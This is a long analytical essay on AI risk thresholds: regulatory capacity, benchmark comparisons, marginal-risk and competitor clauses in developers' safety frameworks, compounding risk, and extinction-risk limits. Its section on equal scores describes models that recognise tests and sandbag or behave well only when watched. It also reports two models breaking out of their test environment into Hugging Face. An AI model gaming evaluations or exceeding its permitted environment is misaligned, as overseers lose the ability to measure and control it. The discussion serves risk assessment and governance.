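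Checking those comparisons in depth would take many experts. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the evaluation unit at 36. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting called for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. They also assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. With that few developers, 36 people could probably review every written justification, but they could not repeat many of the tests.

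### Equal scores and equal risk

The clause relies heavily on benchmark scores, but two models with the same score can pose different risks. Two models might both answer every question on a biology test correctly, even though one could also answer much harder questions. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should help if harder tests exist.

A harder problem is that a model might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Under the clause, its low score would then count as a sign of safety. The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and developers must use methods that minimise the risk of such deception.

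A model could also behave well only while it thinks someone is testing it. Suppose the reference model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and recognises 10% of tests, in which it always behaves well. Testers would see misbehaviour in 1.8% of tests. A new model that misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 82% of tests would produce the same 1.8%. The two would look equally safe, although the new one misbehaves five times as often in real use.

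A model's behaviour can go far beyond what a test is meant to measure. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) says OpenAI confirmed that, in July 2026, two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own initiative, outside their test environment. A benchmark that records only whether a model completes its task could give the same score to a model that stays within its limits and one that doesn't. The incident is not evidence that the models recognised a test.

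A developer can partly correct for test recognition by measuring how often each model recognizes that it is being tested. The Code lists this ability among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a clear increase from the reference model to the new one should count as a known difference under the third condition. Unless the developer can show that the increase doesn't matter, the new model should lose its exemption and go to independent evaluators. The model could recognize their tests too, but they could at least try tests that the developer had not thought of.

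## Marginal risk: frontier AI judged against what is already available

AI developers also compare a new model with everything people can already use, including search engines, textbooks and other companies' models. The marginal risk is the risk that the new model adds. If it gives no more help with a cyberattack than a free model that anyone can download, its marginal risk is close to zero on this view, however dangerous both models are.

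*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the British research institute GovAI, mentions GAMAB as a transport principle related to marginal risk. But a new metro line usually replaces the old one, so the city's total risk doesn't rise if the new line is no more dangerous. A new AI model usually joins the models already in use, so total risk can rise even if the new model is no more dangerous than the others. Some AI developers also reserve the right to lower their safety measures in response to what competitors do. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it do this because a competitor had caused more deaths.

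### Six steps for open-weight models

The comparison became prominent in the debate about open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run and modify a copy. The developer can't monitor those copies or take them back. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging such models by the risk they add to closed models and older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their framework, which an invented case of email fraud can illustrate:

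1. Specify the threat. Criminals use the open model to write emails that trick office workers into giving up passwords.
2. Establish the existing risk without the model. Criminals already send such emails, and some of them work.
3. Examine existing defences, such as spam filters and login codes.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Do the model's emails fool more people, or let criminals send more of them?
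5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition. A filter may catch the new emails as easily as the old ones.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to determine the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that studies often disagreed because each covered different steps. One researcher might show that a model writes persuasive emails while another shows that filters stop them, and both could be right.

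Insufficient evidence of added risk doesn't show that the added risk is small. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. It proposes basing the level of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. An open-weight model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance.

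This directs effort to the models most likely to add something new, but it has two weaknesses. First, the best closed models keep improving, so the same open-weight model could need an audit this year and only a light check two years later, even though its abilities haven't changed. Second, closed models usually have safeguards, which may stop a criminal from getting dangerous help that the model is capable of giving. A less capable open-weight model without working safeguards could therefore still add a lot of risk.

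### Measuring the addition

Researchers can measure part of the added risk by giving the same tasks to people with and without a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use large language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology questions and coding tasks. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5 times.

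The gain varied between tests. On one virology test, novices averaged 0.28 with models and 0.05 without. On a test about human pathogens, the scores were 0.41 and 0.10. A virology test with long written answers showed no gain, with scores of 0.53 and 0.58. Overall, the results are strong evidence that models help novices answer difficult questions, but answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work.

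A randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), made the comparison in a laboratory. Participants attended for up to 160 hours each over eight weeks. One group had the internet, language models and training in how to use the models, and the other had only the internet.

The researchers had to build that second internet. They blocked all known tools based on language models, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read forums and social media but not post there, and they weren't allowed to use email or messaging apps. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory now uses an internet like this. It approximates the world before chatbots reasonably well, so the design can isolate what language models contribute as a group, but not what one more model adds to those already on the market.

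That would need a different control group. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of this kind typically compare a model with internet searches, and that comparing it with other available models could be more useful for judging a particular release. The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose that novices score 5% with the internet, 17% with existing models and 19% with a new one. The new model raises their score by 14 percentage points compared with the internet, but by only two compared with existing models.

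*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the first of these a pre-AI baseline and the second a post-AI baseline, and finds that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which one they use. A claim that a model adds little risk is hard to interpret if the developer does not specify the baseline.

Experiments are less practical for crimes such as ransomware, so *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses estimates. For each type of attack, it estimates the risk if criminals gain nothing from AI and the risk if all of them use it fully, then takes the difference. In an invented example, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year on small firms, 10% succeed, and each success costs $100,000, for a total of $10 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 15%, the total is $22.5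 million. Both rose by half, but the expected loss more than doubled, so a study that measured only the success rate would miss much of the added risk.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases such estimates largely on historical frequencies and past cases, with experts reviewing each scenario. This method suits crimes with a long historical record, but the paper notes that loss of control over an AI system has no such baseline.

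### What developers have promised

By October 2025, 13 AI developers had published safety frameworks explaining when they would restrict or withhold a model. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by competitors' models.

OpenAI uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. That help is measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so models released since then can't make a new one look harmless by comparison.

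OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, includes the moving baseline. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The first version, from 2023, had no such clause, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the new one.

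The Preparedness Framework is still in use. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach when publishing the newer document in May. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) used the framework to rate a model Critical for the first time, because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The competitor clause covers Critical capabilities too. If a competitor released an equally capable model with no safeguards, almost any safeguard would satisfy OpenAI's promise to remain more protective.

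Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to act.

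Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The July 2026 version separates what the company plans to do alone from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to improve safety while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It also says this has not happened yet, so it gave up the old commitment in anticipation of a problem.

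The current policy replaces the old exception with a procedure. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, the report must compare its models and protections with competitors'. It must also explain how much the comparison influenced the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must explicitly approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

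Some comparisons in Anthropic's policy call for more caution instead of less. If Anthropic clearly leads in developing a model that could automate AI research, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them. OpenAI's clause requires it to remain more protective than the competitor it cites, a minimum that Anthropic's procedure lacks. But Anthropic plans separately to keep its current protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what others do.

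The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework allows weaker security for a model if its capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Release decisions also take other companies' safeguards into account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework's statement that releasing a model is less likely to add materially to risk if another company's public model has the same level of dangerous capability and less effective protection against misuse. Google removed a February 2025 statement that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

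Meta's framework of February 2025 includes this comparison in its definition of "critical" risk. Williams and colleagues report that a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, the test would put two models that could each enable the same attack below the threshold, because an attacker without one could use the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

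### When withholding protects no one

An example of deliberate misuse shows the argument for these clauses. Suppose that 1,000 people a year ask a company's model to help them commit fraud, and its filter refuses them all. If they all switch to a free model that gives the same help, the filter has protected no one. It has probably also refused some honest users, such as people who train office staff to recognise fraud. Kapoor and colleagues list benefits of open-weight models that a ban would also sacrifice, including competition, transparency and a wider distribution of power over AI.

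But if only 600 of the fraudsters know about the free model and can run it, the filter still stops 400. Williams and colleagues doubt that criminals always know which model is most useful to them, or that they can always switch easily, particularly from a hosted service to an open-weight model. They think a second unsafe model probably adds something to the first, because a criminal can combine the strengths of the two.

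The argument works better for theft, because a company gains little by guarding a model's weights if an equally capable model is free to download. Williams and colleagues think the EU's code of practice permits comparison with open models for this purpose, but find it less clear whether the code permits comparison with competitors' models for other safeguards.

The marginal risk argument mostly fails for accidents, because harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a certain kind of bad medical advice seriously injures one user in every 100,000 conversations. If a company with ten million conversations a month drops the safeguard that prevents this advice, about 100 more people are seriously injured each month, even if a competitor's model was already giving the same advice to other people.

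Even where the argument is sound, a developer may lack the facts to use it. It has to know how capable the competitor's model is, how well the competitor's safeguards work and what would happen if it weakened its own. Companies don't disclose all their safeguards, and capability is hard to judge. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections while it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A developer that can't always tell how capable its own model is will find it harder to judge a competitor's. It also has a commercial reason to conclude that the competitor is less careful.

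In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argues more broadly that a careful developer can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if that developer didn't exist, because other companies copy its safety practices. This may be true, but nobody can observe the world without that developer to check. Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field, which counts against the claimed reduction.

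### Ten small increases

The comparison is most likely to fail when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose existing AI models contribute to 100 deaths a year, and a developer may release a new model if it raises this number by no more than 10%. Ten companies release one model each, one after another, and each model raises the current number by exactly 10%.

| Release | Increase over the previous total | Deaths added by this release | Total deaths per year |
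|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10 | 110 |
| Second | 10% | 11 | 121 |
| Fifth | 10% | 15 | 161 |
| Eighth | 10% | 19 | 214 |
| Tenth | 10% | 24 | 259 |

Every release passes, but the total is now 2.6 times what it was. A stricter test would only delay the growth. With a limit of 1%, the same increase would take about 96 releases.

The tenth company also adds more than twice as many deaths as the first while reporting the same percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms for this reason. It points out that a given percentage rise in fatal heart attacks means far more deaths than the same percentage rise in fatal shark attacks.

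The calculation is the same as for a series of medical devices, each slightly more dangerous than the last, except that here the increases come from different companies. No single company caused all 159 extra deaths, and each can truthfully say that it kept within the limit. MEM avoids this compounding because its allowance for a new system stays the same as other systems are added. Twenty systems that each use their full allowance double the original death rate, but they would multiply it by 2.65 if engineers recalculated the 5% from the new death rate after each system.

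Real releases won't follow this pattern exactly, so the figure of 2.6 is not a forecast. A model that only equals an existing one may add very little misuse, and better defences can lower the total. But a test that measures only the latest increase would not show whether the total was rising or falling. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines may let absolute risk increase undetected across the industry.

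Risk can also rise suddenly. If one developer releases a powerful model without safeguards, several others may invoke their clauses at once. OpenAI's conditions would require each of them to stay more protective than that developer, but all of them could fall to just above its level, so the least careful company would effectively set the standard for the rest. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a worse possibility, in which companies take account of what they expect competitors to release, and each behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

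Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem of responsibility with a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine. Courts in some countries would still hold every operator liable, since otherwise nobody would answer for a death the operators caused together. Williams and colleagues think AI companies that weaken their safeguards could face similar claims, especially if they had recognised the risk earlier.

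### A fixed date or a limit on the total

The simplest remedy is a baseline that doesn't move. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses what a team could do with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. In the example of ten releases, a limit of 10% above the original 100 deaths would allow the first model and stop the second.

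A fixed date makes accumulated risk visible, but it becomes harder to use as the years pass. Researchers already have to build an artificial internet to imitate the recent past, and they will eventually struggle to find participants who are used to working without AI. A fixed date can also lead to pointless refusals. A small model released in 2026 might fail a comparison with 2021 even though a dozen free models can already do everything it does.

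Developers would therefore do better to report both comparisons. The fixed one shows how far risk has risen, and the current one shows how much a particular decision would change it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers at least to state which they are using, and to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* goes further for open-weight models, saying that a developer must not justify a release by comparing it with its own previous one, because a series of these comparisons is a slippery slope. That restriction seems right, because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model if the total risk turns out too high.

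Another remedy is to limit the total. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" for a single AI system, which limits the expected harm each component may contribute. A regulator could apply the same idea to the industry. If the ten companies had a shared limit of 150 deaths a year, the first four releases would bring the total to 146 and the fifth would exceed the limit. The fifth company could fairly object that it had added the same percentage as the others and was refused only for coming later. The regulator would have to make the earlier companies reduce their share, or accept that the limit favors whoever releases first. It would also need a reasonable estimate of the total, which is much harder to get for AI than for trains.

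Developers can also change the limits they set for themselves. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of their safety frameworks. One threshold originally covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. A later version covers only a model that "has been used" this way, so a model with the ability would not cross the threshold until someone had used it to do so. Another framework first ruled out external release of models rated "high" risk, and later allowed it if the developer had validated safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate. The second change may be sensible, but both show why a company's own threshold is a weak substitute for a limit it can't revise.

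A company can pause releases even when a marginal-risk comparison would permit them. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models by 30 November 2026 so that safety and security could keep up with development. The pause keeps Anthropic from adding to the baseline, but its existing models remain part of it and other developers can still raise it. Amodei's essay announcing the pause also proposed legislation to control the pace of frontier AI across the industry. Limiting the total risk would require such a law, because no developer can impose a limit on its competitors.

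## Harms with no existing counterpart: loss of control and extinction

A legal limit on the total risk from AI would need a number. For some harms, regulators can base this number on past harm, since they know roughly how many people human drivers kill and how much money fraudsters steal. They have no such figure for humans permanently losing control of advanced AI, because it has never happened. GAME offers little help, since there is nothing suitable to compare AI with. MEM gives a limit, but one senior researcher's estimate of the risk of human extinction is about a thousand times higher.

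### Sorting AI harms by their counterparts

| AI harm | Existing counterpart | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Car crashes, wrong prescriptions | A person doing the same task | Human error rates |
| Cyberattacks, fraud | The same crime without AI | Past losses, and estimates of what AI adds |
| Permanent loss of control, permanent concentration of power | None in that form | Theory, small incidents and expert opinion |

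Utah began a pilot in October 2026 that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Doctors already write these prescriptions, so the state can compare the AI's mistakes with theirs. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, which allows a direct but small comparison. Even if the AI made no serious mistakes in 100 cases, the state could use the rule of three to rule out only serious-error rates above about 3%.

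Cyberattacks are harder to assess, but criminals were breaking into computers long before language models existed. Analysts can therefore estimate marginal risk by comparing losses with and without AI.

Only the milder forms of loss of control have an existing counterpart. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little economic damage for US agencies to treat it as a national-level event. A strict loss of control is permanent.

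If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, that is a small deviation, and careless employees have done the same. The company could apply GAME by requiring the agent to delete records no more often than employees with the same access do. But no employee has ever taken permanent control of a society, so for a deviation that extreme there is no existing risk to compare against. A good record on small deviations would reveal little about the extreme ones, just as Waymo's record on ordinary crashes reveals little about faults that its whole fleet shares.

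### GAME without a reference system

French law lets a driverless road project with no comparable system rely on a specific study, but the study still needs a target level of risk. For shuttles, STRMTG could take one from human drivers' accident records. For loss of control, a developer would have to carry out a study under GAME, but GAME wouldn't specify how low the risk must be. A regulator might look for a reference level in the risks of natural extinction, nuclear war or the abuse of power by human institutions.

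Humanity's survival is the longest safety record available. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use it to put an upper bound on the combined risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and unidentified natural causes. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), so a high rate would make humanity's long survival extremely unlikely.

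| Survival record | Rate that gives a 1-in-10 chance of lasting so long | Rate that gives a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| *Homo sapiens* with older fossils, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Since the split from Neanderthals, 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

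Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural extinction rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Because only survivors can do this calculation, the result could be biased, so they tested it with several models of how long a species needs to develop science. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The survival record becomes useless only if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, which they consider implausible because chance would then have no effect on the timing.

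The natural rate is still a poor reference for GAME, because AI would add to natural risks such as asteroids, not replace them. An AI system that matched the natural rate would double the total risk of extinction. The figures above are also upper limits, so the true rate may be far lower. If a regulator allowed AI a risk of 1 in 87,000 and the natural rate were 1 in 870,000, the total risk would be eleven times the natural rate.

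Nuclear war seems a closer counterpart, because people built the weapons and governments have had them for decades. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their limits do not cover it, since early humans faced no such danger. A nuclear war could also kill billions of people without wiping out humanity. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

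The record is also short. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but 81 years without one rule out only rates above about 3.7% a year. Nuclear deterrence would also fail the French test for a reference system, because the Cuban missile crisis was a near-accident on the largest possible scale. People tolerate the danger because they see no easy way to end it, which is a bad reason to accept a second danger of the same size.

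Existing institutions are a more useful comparison for concentration of power, because rulers have often seized power illegally. So far their rule has always ended, because they died, their soldiers refused orders or rivals overthrew them. If AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials, a ruler might no longer depend on people who could refuse orders.

A regulator could still compare safeguards one by one, as French engineers compare the functions of a tram. For example, if an unlawful order to shoot protesters now needs the cooperation of hundreds of people, an automated security force should not reduce that number to one. This version of GAME doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability, but it would preserve only the safeguards that somebody had thought to list.

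### What MEM allows

MEM can be applied without a reference system. Its usual limit of 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year, applied to 8.2 billion people, allows 82,000 expected deaths a year. An AI system could reach that total by killing 82,000 people every year in scattered accidents, or by carrying a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing everyone and otherwise killing nobody. The two cases are equivalent under MEM because each person's risk is the same.

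After a year with 82,000 scattered deaths, investigators could find the fault and a government could ban the system, but after extinction nobody could correct anything and no later generations would be born. MEM leaves out both differences because it counts only the yearly risk to people who are alive.

Differential risk aversion, which lowers the limit for accidents that kill many people, would distinguish the two cases. Suppose that, as in the earlier train example, the limit above 100 deaths falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths. For 8.2 billion deaths it becomes 10⁻⁵ × 100 / (8.2 × 10⁹), or about 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ a year. That is once in eight trillion years, about 600 times the age of the universe.

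No developer could demonstrate such a low risk, so the curve would in effect ban any system with a credible route to extinction. Some people would welcome a ban, but the curve is weak support for one, because engineers devised it for accidents such as train crashes, and applying it here means extrapolating from hundreds of deaths to billions. A regulator who wanted a limit stricter than the ordinary one but short of a ban would have to decide how much worse extinction is than the same expected number of scattered deaths. If the regulator judged it a hundred times worse, the limit would be one in ten million a year.

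### An estimate a thousand times the limit

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*). Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" had more than 110 million views.

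Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year, which is a thousand times the usual MEM limit and about four thousand times the newer limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because MEM limits one system, while Hubinger's estimate covers everything all developers might build in a decade. But even if a hundred systems shared that risk equally, each would exceed its limit tenfold.

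A more serious problem is that Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. STRMTG could count crashes and divide by distance, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Experience won't settle the matter soon either, because someone who put the risk at 10% would already have given humanity a 90% chance of surviving to 2036.

Other experts give figures of similar size, but for different events. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several:

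- The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability in 2023 that AI "turns out catastrophic".
- Dario Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%.
- In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, on the assumption that AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

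A civilisation could suffer a catastrophe without going extinct, and none of these figures is for a single decade. The experts have also read many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong for AI to meet the limit. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that Hubinger is right and a 99% chance that the risk is zero. Their estimate of the risk is then 1% of 1% a year, or 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the limit. They would have to be 99.9% sure that Hubinger is wrong for the risk to be acceptable under MEM.

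The same arithmetic could make any wild prediction look unacceptable, which is a fair objection to banning a technology because one person has named a large number. The objection is less convincing when that person leads safety research at a company that builds the technology and can explain how the harm might happen. Such an estimate at least justifies the specific study that GAME would require anyway.

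### Counting the deaths that AI might prevent

The calculations so far count the risk that AI would add, but not the dangers people already face. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped bring the idea of extinction through AI to wide attention, includes those dangers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, building it would be like risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

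In the simplest version, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If successful superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. Bostrom also allows for changes in quality of life, and doubling it in the 20-year case raises the limit to 67%.

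That model offers only a choice between now and never, so Bostrom adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. Each year of delay costs the average person a 2.5% chance of dying from ordinary causes. The best moment to launch comes when another year of safety work would save fewer lives than this. Rearranging the formula gives the risk at that moment:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

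Here m₀ is the present yearly death rate, 0.025, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, about 0.0007, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and in the model it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6%. If the risk halves every year, that threshold is 3.4%. As long as some delay is worthwhile, the threshold doesn't depend on the initial risk.

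The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for a more cautious model. The model discounts the future by 3% a year and assumes that people are reluctant to gamble their present lives for much longer ones. It also assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. The table shows the best waiting time, followed by the risk that remains at launch.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
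|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait, 20% | No wait, 50% | Never launch |
| 1% | 4 days, 20% | 4.4 years, 48% | 31.7 years, 58% |
| 10% | 1.1 years, 18% | 8.4 years, 21% | 12.5 years, 21% |
| 50% | 2.3 years, 4% | 3.6 years, 4% | 4.2 years, 4% |
| 90% | 1.2 years, 1.3% | 1.6 years, 1.3% | 1.8 years, 1.3% |

Bostrom then assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers can study a finished system, and slow down again after they solve the easier problems. This favours moving quickly towards the capability and pausing briefly before full deployment. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year until the system is finished. The best pause is then 3.6 months, which leaves a risk of about 8%. At the usual MEM limit, a person would take about 8,000 years to accumulate that much risk.

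Safety tests can improve the decision about when to launch. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't, instead of setting a fixed date. But Bostrom assumes the tests are fairly weak. They can distinguish a terrible system from a passable one, but usually not a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He also lists ways a pause could do harm, for example by moving development to less careful countries or by becoming permanent.

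### Whose baseline

The model counts only people who are alive now, and this choice largely determines the result. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would replace the 2.5% yearly risk of individual death with the yearly risk of extinction. If the natural extinction risk is 1 in 87,000 a year and safety improves by 10% a year, they would wait until the risk from AI had fallen to about 1 in 9,000. If nuclear war and engineered diseases raised the background risk to 0.1% a year, they would wait only until the risk from AI had fallen to about 0.9%.

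Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launching against a background risk in this way. It finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. Bostrom also cites his own 2003 work, in which very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

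In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects strongly to leaving out future generations and doubts that the model reflects what living people want. Haggstrom expects that most of them would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Replying to a similar criticism on the forum, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse counting only existing people as his overall view, but that it might be part of a better one. Haggstrom considers this kind of answer an evasion, because policymakers may act on the conclusion and forget the qualification.

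The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse a risky operation, but nobody could opt out of the risk that a superintelligence kills everyone. Haggstrom would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority vote would still impose the risk on those who voted against it, though far more people would have a say than if a company decided alone.

Consent matters more because people's interests differ, as Bostrom acknowledges. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, reaching about 7% after ten years. A healthy 10-year-old has less than a 1% chance of dying in the meantime, so waiting is better for the child. For a 90-year-old, ten years may well be too long to wait. MEM starts from the safest age group, which has the most to lose from an early launch, whereas Bostrom's average gives weight to people close to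 death.

### Modal shift and the cure for ageing

STRMTG doesn't let a tram project count modal shift, meaning the lives saved on the roads when people take the tram instead of driving. The same rule would exclude Bostrom's main argument, because an AI project couldn't count the deaths from ageing it would prevent.

The benefit that STRMTG excludes is much more certain than the one Bostrom counts. Planners can estimate how many drivers will switch to a tram and how dangerous driving is, but nobody has tested whether superintelligence can keep people's death rate at that of a 20-year-old. About 62 million people die each year, so a developer who could count them all as lives to be saved could justify almost any risk. Even if AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, which equals 82 million expected deaths a year, AI would still be justified under the simplest model because each survivor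 would gain more than a thousand years of life.

But refusing to count these lives has a drawback. If superintelligence could have cured ageing but a strict standard kept it from ever being built, the loss would be far greater than from any tram line that proved too expensive to build. A regulator should therefore not treat the French ban as proof that the benefits of AI are irrelevant.

Much depends on whether a safer route leads to the same benefits, as a safer tram would. If specialised medical AI could slow ageing, deaths from ageing would be a reason to build it before superintelligence. Bostrom accepts part of this argument, saying that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence.

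### Absolute limits for AI

If a target can't be derived from an existing risk, somebody has to choose one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives examples of targets from other industries. In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable.

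AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. These thresholds describe what a model can do but don't specify how much harm its developer would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's framework a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because the framework only implied one through its capability thresholds. The paper advised the company to state the greatest risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability combined with a severity, such as the number of deaths.

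Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to set their capability thresholds. They would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about particular models, because risk estimates are still unreliable. The researchers think regulators should ultimately set the limits on risk.

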